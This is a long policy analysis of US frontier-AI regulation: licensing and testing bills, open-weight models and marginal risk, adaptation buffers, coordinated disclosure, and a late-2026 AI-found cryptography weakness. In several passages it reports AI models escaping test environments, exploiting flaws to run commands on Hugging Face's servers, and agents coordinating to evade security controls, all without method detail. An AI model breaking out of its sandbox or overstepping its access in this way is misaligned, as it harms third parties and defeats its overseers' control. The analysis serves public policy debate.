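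A limit on capability growth would be difficult to apply. The regulator would need an agreed measure of capability that developers could not easily game, and a model can improve quickly on one skill while barely changing on another. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, but a developer with a more efficient training method could stay within the limit and still make a much stronger model.

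The SAFE AI draft also includes an ambitious liability rule that would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would shift some of the missing cost in the earlier example back onto the developer. The wording reported by Hashim and colleagues fits an AI agent that breaks into another company's network better than it fits a criminal who asks a model for help, because in the second case the criminal commits the harmful act. The testing and blocking powers therefore probably matter more for dual-use capabilities than the liability rule does.

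The sponsors present the bill partly as a response to past incidents. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that models have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems while companies write their own rules. Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says more mildly that companies should show they have "done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use.

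Timing is the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later, in July 2028 if the bill became law in January 2027. Until then, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but would not have the evaluators whose job is to recognise one. That is a long gap, given that Anthropic alone released several generations of its strongest model in 2026. A phased start, with testing of the few largest developers first, would fit the argument for the bill better than a single long delay.

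### Federal rules and stronger state laws

Earlier federal proposals would have taken power away from the states. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, includes a voluntary federal testing programme and would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override three existing state laws on frontier developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also restrict state law. The July version of FRONTIER would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reports. Its sponsors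 had in mind the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315.

As supporters of binding rules had urged, none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Congress to set minimum requirements that states could add to. They also wanted the government, not the companies, to write the standards.

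Developers fairly complain about a patchwork of fifty state laws, and a model released in one state is in practice available in all of them. But a single national rule is an improvement only if it is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces, and so far the states have moved faster than Congress. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California lawmakers opened their new session in December with bills on independent oversight and on AI systems that improve themselves.

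### Who should run the tests

A developer knows its model best, but it also profits from a favourable test result. An outside tester can apply the same test to every company, so that a regulator can compare the results. Governments also have an advantage in biology and nuclear security, because some of the knowledge needed to judge whether a model's advice would work is classified.

Supporters disagree about whether the testers should be officials or licensed private firms. Under the FRONTIER bill, the company being assessed hires its own verifier, much as companies hire their own financial auditors. In both cases, the firm doing the checking may go easy on a client it hopes to keep. To address this risk, the bill calls for the GAO, Congress's audit office, to report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the AI industry.

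The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint that relies on private assessors and notes that the industry to supply them does not yet exist. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. It also warns that a testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

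Government testing looks like the better choice while there are only five developers. Overseeing them would take far fewer inspectors than an aviation or drug regulator employs, and a private testing market would take time to develop. The case weakens if many more companies reach the frontier, or if the government cannot pay enough to hire people who can bring out a model's full capabilities. An understaffed agency with the power to approve models would either delay harmless ones or approve dangerous ones.

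The timing of tests also matters. *Newsweek* quotes Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer, on an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another organisation's infrastructure. The incident arose in research, before any public release, so a test at release would have come too late. This supports SAFE AI's requirement to test before internal use. A test before release should normally be early enough to guard against misuse by outsiders, provided nobody steals the model's weights first.

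### Support from large developers

Some of the companies that would have to obey these rules now ask for them. OpenAI called for mandatory testing in September 2026, and CSIS notes that it had publicly supported licences for powerful models in 2023. Microsoft joined the call for mandatory testing in December. In a post quoted by Newsweek, Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that in 2027 governments would need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law".

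Critics see self-interest in this. A large company can afford a compliance department, while a start-up may have to hire lawyers instead of researchers. A licence can also take months to obtain, and established companies can keep selling in the meantime. Because regulators depend on the industry for expertise, the largest companies also tend to have the most influence over the standards. These critics argue that safety law would protect the leading companies from competition whether or not it made anyone safer.

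The usual reply is that the rules leave small companies out. California's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and FRONTIER's July version reserves its verification requirement for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model for a hospital would fall far below either threshold. The reply is convincing for today's small firms, but less so for a company about to become a serious rival, which would face the full cost of the rules as it crossed the threshold. Graduated duties, such as FRONTIER's three tiers, reduce this sudden cost, and a publicly funded tester would reduce it further because the newcomer would not have to pay for its own assessment.

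Exempting small companies also reduces safety. Spending and revenue are poor guides to whether a model can find software flaws or help with a pathogen, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls over time. A legislature that raises the thresholds to protect competition will exempt more of the models that could cause harm.

There is evidence that large companies may instead use their influence to get weaker laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and *Politico* had published. He judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it would arguably make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. He also feared that passing it would prevent stronger regulation later. If he is right, a company's support for "regulation"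 reveals little until the text is available, and the details to check are who sets the standard, who runs the test and whether anyone can block a release.

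## The view that law should target harmful uses and leave models open

Frontier safety frameworks and the bills now before Congress put most of their controls on the model and the company that makes it. Many open-source developers, technology investors and academic researchers think this is the wrong place for them. They argue that a model is a general tool, and that whether its answers do harm depends on who receives them and what that person does next. They want the law to punish harmful conduct, such as fraud and hacking, and to regulate how organisations deploy AI in risky settings, while leaving developers free to publish their models' weights.

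### Why harm depends on use

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to look at a document, as an ordinary office message would. The harmful part is in a file or on a web page that isn't part of the model's input, so a model could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

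Better protection against jailbreaks would not help, because the criminal has not broken any of the model's rules. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want society to put most of its defences at the points where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology. Most of an attacker's questions would be about biology in general, so ensuring that a model never helped an attacker would require it to refuse all bioengineering questions.

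IBM researchers call this idea "usage governance". In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) point out that occasional mistakes may not matter when a model summarises a film review but could matter a great deal when it summarises a legal contract. The US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews also targets use. According to *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, the commission is not pursuing the makers of the models that write such reviews, and a model could hardly distinguish an honest customer from a spammer.

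The investment firm a16z, which funds AI start-ups and so has a stake in how AI is regulated, compares models to hammers in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but it has no special rules for making hammers. Governments do license the makers of explosives, however, so people who use this comparison still have to show that a frontier model is more like a hammer than an explosive.

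Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. A reply to their essay, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues more moderately that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it. The biology example supports the reply. Anthropic's filters now block far less biology than they once did but still restrict virology and toxicology, so a developer can refuse a fairly narrow range of requests without refusing the whole field. Some legitimate virologists are still refused, and phishing has no similarly narrow range of requests to block.

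### Marginal risk in six steps

If harm depends on use, a government deciding about open models needs to know how much harm they add to what people can already do without them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method for estimating this marginal risk. Their 25 authors include employees of Meta and Hugging Face, companies that publish or host open models. One of their worked examples is automated flaw-finding:

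1. Identify the threat. Attackers use a model to search software for flaws automatically. They may be lone hackers, small groups or states, with very different resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already have automated tools, including "fuzzers", which feed a program unexpected inputs to see what breaks it. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
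3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything. They also run the same search tools themselves and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating flaw-finding with open models. A closed developer can monitor its users, but it would struggle to separate attackers from legitimate testers.
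5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Language models can extend existing fuzzers, and defenders have better access to their own systems, so analysis at machine speed should help them more.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models do not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

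Based on these answers, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low. But the same method led them to find considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people, because users were already making many of them with open image models and the defences were weak. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out parts of the analysis. These gaps helped explain why researchers kept reaching different conclusions about the same models, though they did not make the studies' warnings wrong.

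The answer for flaw-finding is now out of date. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its models had combined several previously unknown flaws during an internal security test, escaped the test environment and run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Those models were closed, but *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by only four to seven months. This evidence is about ability and does not show that anyone has committed crimes with open models. Still, the fourth and fifth steps need repeating for current models before anyone relies on the 2024 finding.

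### What open weights offer

Researchers need the weights for many studies of how a model works inside. They may also need a version without safety filters, or want to repeat an experiment that used a closed model the company has since retired. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that some research requires more than the weights. To trace a model's bias to its source, for example, researchers also need the training data.

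Privacy is a more everyday benefit of open models. A hospital can run one on its own computers so that patient records never go to the developer, but running a model this way also prevents the developer from seeing misuse.

Open weights help competition because a small company can adapt a published model without paying to train one. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million processor-hours, or about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. They doubted that open models would do much to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing. But they expected more variety among the products built on open models, which would make it less likely that one fault would affect everyone at once.

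The security argument is the most relevant to dual-use capabilities. In July 2026 more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Stout adds that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, but a local open model might cheaply check for phishing on all of them. The signatories include Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, which sell chips or computing that customers use to run open models.

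Their argument is a good one for organisations that cannot send private code to another company. But a capable open model reaches attackers on the same day as defenders, while staged access gives defenders a head start. The letter also compares open weights with open-source software, where many people find and fix mistakes. The comparison only partly holds, because an attacker has no reason to install a safer version of a model.

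### From the NTIA report to current US policy

President Biden's 2023 executive order asked the Commerce Department for a report on open weights, which the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published on 30 July 2024. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out three options: restrict the publication of weights, monitor the risks while preparing to respond, or accept or promote openness. NTIA chose monitoring. It wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on the results, while keeping the option to restrict certain classes of weights later. It found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

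Later policy has mostly left American open models alone. A Commerce Department export rule exempted published weights because their benefits "currently outweigh the risks", according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration began to withdraw that rule in May 2025. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, rules out mandatory licensing. It also targets harmful use by directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

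The order also set up voluntary government testing of models with advanced cyber abilities. In August the White House told companies that the testing would cover only closed American models. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that open-weight models from US developers are exempt. They might face review later if their abilities jump, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Hess (2026) notes in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the government has no plans to publish the framework. A White House technology strategy from the same month did not mention open weights, although Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that a separate AI plan was still due.

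The exemption is hard to justify as a safety measure. If an open and a closed model have the same hacking ability, the open one needs testing more, because its developer cannot correct a mistake after release. The exemption makes sense only while American open models are clearly less capable than the closed ones, and a rule based on capability would cover that situation without an exemption.

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and the US government has treated them with more suspicion. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had neither banned them nor put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. It was relying instead on narrower measures such as procurement bans. *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, in The Information,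 reports that in November the government and American AI companies also tightened Chinese developers' access to chips and to the outputs of American models.

### Who would hold the power to license

A licensing law could end open release without mentioning it, for example by requiring developers to watch for misuse and to withdraw a model if the regulator orders it. A company that has published its model's weights cannot do either, while one that offers its model through an API can. The law would in effect reserve the most capable models for companies that keep them closed.

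Those companies would then decide what most people may do with AI. Kapoor and colleagues worry that a closed developer alone sets the limits of acceptable behaviour, even for models that people use to find information or do their jobs. Stout thinks a ban on open weights would give a small group of US firms a legally protected market. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), objected on similar grounds to holding developers liable for every misuse of a general tool.

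Officials would gain power too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Lennett's publication in June 2026 that even a voluntary review could give officials influence over how models are developed and used, including their content. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used power it already had when it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Mythos 5 and Fable 5 available to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Customers running an open model on their own machines could have kept using it.

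The government has since let the models return. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold, but conceded that licensing might be necessary. The episode is a stronger argument against open-ended discretion than against licensing, since a statute with published criteria would have constrained the department. Openness also spreads power less widely than its supporters suggest if most users end up depending on a few Chinese developers.

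### Free speech and innovation

An approval requirement also faces a constitutional objection in the United States. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", an official order that blocks publication in advance. If model weights count as speech, requiring a licence to publish them could be a prior restraint.

Lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects the release of model weights. In the Lawfare essay *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Another Lawfare essay treats language models as close to "pure speech", which would mean that government restrictions on them had to pass the courts' most demanding test. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First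 Amendment probably does not protect weights, but that restricting their open release would still be an administrative prior restraint.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme while the question remains open. This seems sensible, because short deadlines and quick access to court would also limit the kind of discretion that Anthropic's customers experienced in June. Some existing powers may not cover free downloads. Stout points out that openly published software generally falls outside US export rules, and that the main law on emergency economic powers exempts "informational materials".

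The innovation argument is that making developers wait for permission slows progress. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to the country's lead in AI. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues for evaluating systems continuously in use rather than certifying them once before release, because some of the tools they will use do not exist yet. But a developer can do this only for models it hosts, so the proposal is hard to reconcile with open release.

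Rules on use are also not always lighter than rules on models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, has highlighted the idea that they often reach much further than they seem to (*What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Hyperdimensional). A rule for frontier developers affects a handful of companies, while a rule on using AI in medicine or hiring can affect thousands of organisations.

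### Acting after the harm

Criminal law mostly acts after someone has been hurt. This is tolerable for phishing, where each attack does limited damage and defenders learn from it. But a prosecution cannot undo an epidemic, and a person willing to start one is unlikely to fear prison. There may also be no criminal to prosecute, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Stout's response to that incident is that AI companies should secure their own test environments, which places a duty on developers rather than users. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that rules on either models or uses may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier AI, and proposed regulating large developers themselves.

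Supporters can move the legal duty earlier without licensing models. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Farahany describes a proposal for reporting harms from AI the way doctors report harmful effects of drugs. Duties on hosts could cover much of the use of the largest open models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. They would miss an attacker with enough private hardware, which is easier to get for smaller models. To guard against rare catastrophes, regulators therefore need controls that work before release as well as rules on conduct.

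### Copies that nobody can recall

The signatories of Microsoft's letter concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released. This is a problem for NTIA's plan to monitor now and restrict later. If monitoring reveals a dangerous ability in a published model, a restriction can stop the next model but cannot recall the published one. The plan therefore needs good tests before publication, which the August exemption leaves out.

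One reply is that the abilities of closed models also spread. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of another, which it can collect through an ordinary API. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Another reply is that a US ban on publishing weights would not stop foreign developers from publishing theirs. Keeping a model closed therefore delays the spread of its abilities but seldom prevents it. The delay is still valuable if defenders use the time to repair their systems, and publishing the weights eliminates that delay.

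### Small risks that add up

The marginal-risk test can also fail when applied repeatedly. Suppose existing tools and models cause 100 units of harm a year, and a government accepts any open model that adds no more than 10% to the current level. If each model adds the full 10%, the first release raises the harm to 110 and the second to 121. After eight releases, all of which pass the test, the harm has more than doubled to 100 × 1.1⁸, or about 214. Closed developers can have the same problem, since Anthropic's policy allows it to argue that a model adds little to the risk from its competitors' models.

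Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with baselines other than the present, which makes a solution possible. A government could measure every model against the harm in a fixed year and set a ceiling of, say, 150. The fourth release would bring the total to 146 and the fifth to 161, so the fifth would exceed the ceiling. Its developer could fairly complain that earlier models had caused most of the increase, and that blocking this one would prevent only about 15 units of harm.

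The example also assumes that defences do not improve. If they improved enough to cut harm by 9% between releases, the total would barely change, because 1.1 × 0.91 is about 1. A fixed baseline combined with regular counts of actual harm would show which case applies. The counts would be least reliable for open models on private machines, where neither the developer nor a host can see how they are used.

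## The view that society should prepare for capabilities that will spread

People who expect dangerous capabilities to spread despite closed models and licensing laws want governments and companies to use whatever delay those measures bring to build defences. By the time attackers get a model as capable as the closed ones, hospitals should have fixed the security flaws in their software and health agencies should be able to spot an unusual outbreak quickly. Many would keep some restrictions too, but they think a society that relies on restrictions alone will be unprepared when those restrictions fail.

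### Why restriction weakens over time

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between changing AI capabilities and adapting to them. Refusal training, staged access and licences change what models can do or who can use them. Adaptation reduces the harm from a capability without limiting the capability or its spread. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate.

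They expect restriction to get harder mainly because training gets cheaper. By one estimate, OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train its GPT-3 model in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If costs kept falling at that rate, a dangerous ability that cost $100 million to develop would cost $100,000 six years later. A regulator can monitor the few organisations able to spend $100 million, but hardly everyone able to spend $100,000.

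The policy researcher Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier from rules aimed at a fixed level of ability. A government can always track the most advanced models by looking at the largest training runs. But a model that can help a novice attack the power grid is just as dangerous after better models appear, and by then many more people can build or run one.

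Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls are easier to enforce because weapons depend on enriched uranium, but they have still required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out. Capable models that run on local hardware have no such bottleneck, and the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that safeguards copied from nuclear controls are no longer enough.

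In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI can weaken defences because it leaves many organisations dependent on the same few systems. They favour resilience, by which they mean many separate defences that are worth having however AI develops.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. A good forecast lets them start earlier. If *W* is the warning time before the capability first appears, *B* the length of the buffer and *D* the time needed to build a defence, the defence is ready before the capability is widely available when *D* ≤ *W* + *B*.

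Suppose a hospital group needs 18 months to replace its oldest systems. Developers predict a hacking ability three months before a model has it, and open models gain it nine months after that model does. The hospitals have 12 months to prepare and are exposed for the remaining six. Toner would lengthen *B* by delaying the open release of new capabilities, and *W* by running more trials that measure how much models help people cause harm. Money and staff can shorten *D*.

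The buffer may be very short. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, as the British estimate suggests, these hospitals would be exposed for even longer. In June 2026 intelligence agencies issued a joint statement about AI-powered attacks, warning that "The timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies wrote of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. With so little time, defenders can finish only work they have already planned and paid for.

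### Where each measure interrupts a harm

Bernardi and colleagues trace how an AI capability is developed, spreads and is used, causing an initial harm and then a wider impact. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write phishing messages to particular employees of an arms manufacturer, steals the company's files and sells them to a foreign state. The company could make its staff's contact details harder to find, which they call avoidance because it hinders the use. It could train staff to recognise such messages, which is defence against the initial harm. It could also plant false documents, a remedy that makes the stolen files less useful.

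The table applies these categories to two larger threats, using examples from Bernardi and colleagues and from Toner.

| Type of measure | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International cooperation to find and prosecute attackers | Screening of DNA orders and other key materials |
| Defence | Faster patching, replacement of weak cryptography, shared warnings | Disease monitoring, protective equipment |
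| Remedy | Backup power, rehearsed repairs, compensation | Rapid production of vaccines and treatments |

Faster patching gives attackers less time to exploit a known flaw. AI can help because defenders get the best models first, as in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for cyber defenders. Bernardi and colleagues think the balance could shift toward defence if frontier systems found and fixed flaws faster than widely available systems could exploit them. But someone still has to test and install each patch, often on a machine that cannot easily be switched off. Besides better tools, Toner therefore wants a large programme to help infrastructure operators change how they work.

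Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests by comparing each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, checking who the customer is, and questioning or refusing suspicious orders. This works whichever AI model the customer consulted and whether or not it had safeguards. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen. The rule did not cover buyers with private money. Screening also fails if a supplier does not take part, and it may miss a new design that resembles no known dangerous sequence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes defensive AI trained partly on malicious DNA designs, which might help detect such new designs.

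Incident response starts from the assumption that some attacks will succeed. A hospital with its own generators can keep treating patients during a power cut, and a city that has practised restarting its grid will probably do it faster. The intelligence agencies similarly told executives that they must be confident their controls would work in a real incident, and that just having controls was not enough.

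Some weaknesses are too fundamental to patch. If the mathematics behind an encryption method turns out to be weak, for example, engineers have to replace the method everywhere it is used, which can take years.

### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

Defenders can use a buffer only if someone tells them that it has begun. Security researchers already have a custom for this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a similar process for the abilities of AI models:

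1. A finder discovers a worrying ability. The finder may be the developer, testing its own model, or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, a clearinghouse that Congress would designate within the US government. Some reports would be mandatory and others voluntary.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports by importance, using categories that developers and agencies have agreed on, and passes the noteworthy ones to defenders before the public learns of them.
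4. The defenders investigate and respond. Government agencies, organised in working groups with a named lead, judge the likely impact and fix weak points in society's defences. AI companies contain the immediate risk and help with longer-term countermeasures. Companies that rent out computing power can add security, keep records and help with enforcement.

In one example, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks and reports this, which lets the government and AI companies use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure. In another, someone improves an open-source biological design tool so that it helps noticeably with designing pathogens. The government can then only track progress and gradually develop countermeasures. Early warning is therefore less useful here, although the danger may be greater.

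O'Brien and colleagues admit that there is no precise definition of what companies should report. Companies may flood the coordinator with reports if they fear being punished for not reporting, or report nothing if they are unsure whether the law protects their reports. The paper was written when Biden's order still required some reporting to the government, so the mandatory part of the proposal now needs a new legal basis. The proposal also covers only American companies and agencies, so it has no way to warn allies or hear from foreign developers.

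### The threat fusion centre

Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre, a permanent body where government and companies would share what they know. Her main evidence is the government's forced withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. The two sides had no shared set of facts and no standard process, so they improvised the rules in what she calls a "pickup game".

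O'Brien and colleagues mostly want finders to pass information to the government. Hersman is also concerned with what the government knows and companies do not, especially how hostile groups and states are trying to obtain and use AI. Most of this information is highly classified. Without it, a developer may spend months guarding against an unlikely attacker while overlooking one that intelligence officers already know about.

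Hersman thinks the need is greatest in biology. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and agencies already have ways to exchange warnings about them. Biological attacks are rare, so there are few cases to learn from, and government and industry have no established channel for sharing information.

The two proposals would work better together. A coordinator that knows nothing of attackers' plans will struggle to tell which reports are urgent. If companies have no duty to report, a fusion centre depends on their goodwill, and Hersman says trust is running low. Under either proposal, classified warnings would still be of little use to the thousands of hospitals and water companies whose staff have no clearance to read them.

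### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and exact dates of discovery, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

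The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the affected cryptography has to be replaced. The US standards agency, NIST, has already issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist future quantum computers. The companies say their findings do not affect these standards. Both are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their most critical systems sooner.

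Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. It told them to find and remove several older methods, and suggested larger versions of established ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. In a joint statement with two other federal cyber offices, it also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

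Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The agency kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the dates "aren't optional". About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

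The NSA calls for action before the attack is practical because, it says, adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Suppose a message has to stay secret for ten years and an attack becomes practical in three. A new encryption method installed next year will protect messages sent after that, but it cannot protect the copy an adversary has already made. Part of the buffer has therefore already gone for stored secrets. There is more time to replace digital signatures, which show that software comes from its real maker, because doing so before the attack becomes practical will usually be soon enough.

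The companies and agencies largely followed the order that O'Brien and colleagues recommend, in which finders tell the government and the government tells selected defenders before the public. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, was among those briefed. But there was no agreed rule about what to tell everyone else, and much of the secrecy did not last. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the early reactions. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common method, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Cloudflare's chief executive told people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by 7 December, sources had named elliptic-curve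 cryptography to *The New York Times*.

In those five days, organisations that use several encryption algorithms had to guess which to replace first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, calls panic "an expensive way to do major IT upgrades". Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST speak for it instead of the NSA. The NSA is an awkward choice of coordinator because it also collects foreign intelligence and can benefit from weak encryption. It would probably have been better to name the algorithm at once and withhold only the method of attack. Naming it would have told adversaries where to look, but the guidance already gave them a strong hint.

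Anthropic had been more open about earlier findings. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks, published in July, on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher, and explains that neither affected systems in use. In November Anthropic found a theoretical quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, and showed it to outside cryptographers two weeks before publishing. Their report, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concluded that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs, and advised everyone to continue switching to post-quantum standards. It also recommended designing systems so that one method can quickly replace another, a general form of adaptation that prepares for weaknesses nobody has found yet.

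Outsiders cannot make a similar assessment of the December findings because they do not know what an attack would cost, whether another government already has one, or how long other laboratories will need to find it. Tangermann relays that Anthropic had known since at least October and that OpenAI replicated the result in November. Two discoveries so close together would suggest a short buffer, though less strongly if OpenAI knew what to look for.

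The NSA has stopped AI companies' research on cryptography and proposed rules for future work, according to a Reuters report that Soghoian cites. Soghoian thinks this is unwise and will not work. The two companies also argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A short halt while the most important systems change over might be defensible, but a long one would deprive defenders of the warnings they need to adapt.

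### Harms that nobody can patch

Cryptography is a favourable case for this view because a replacement already existed, but biology is much harder. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, while a new vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured, then given to people one at a time. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and a contagious disease spreads without further effort. Critics conclude that for such harms a buffer of months is almost useless, and that the only safe course is to keep the capability from spreading at all.

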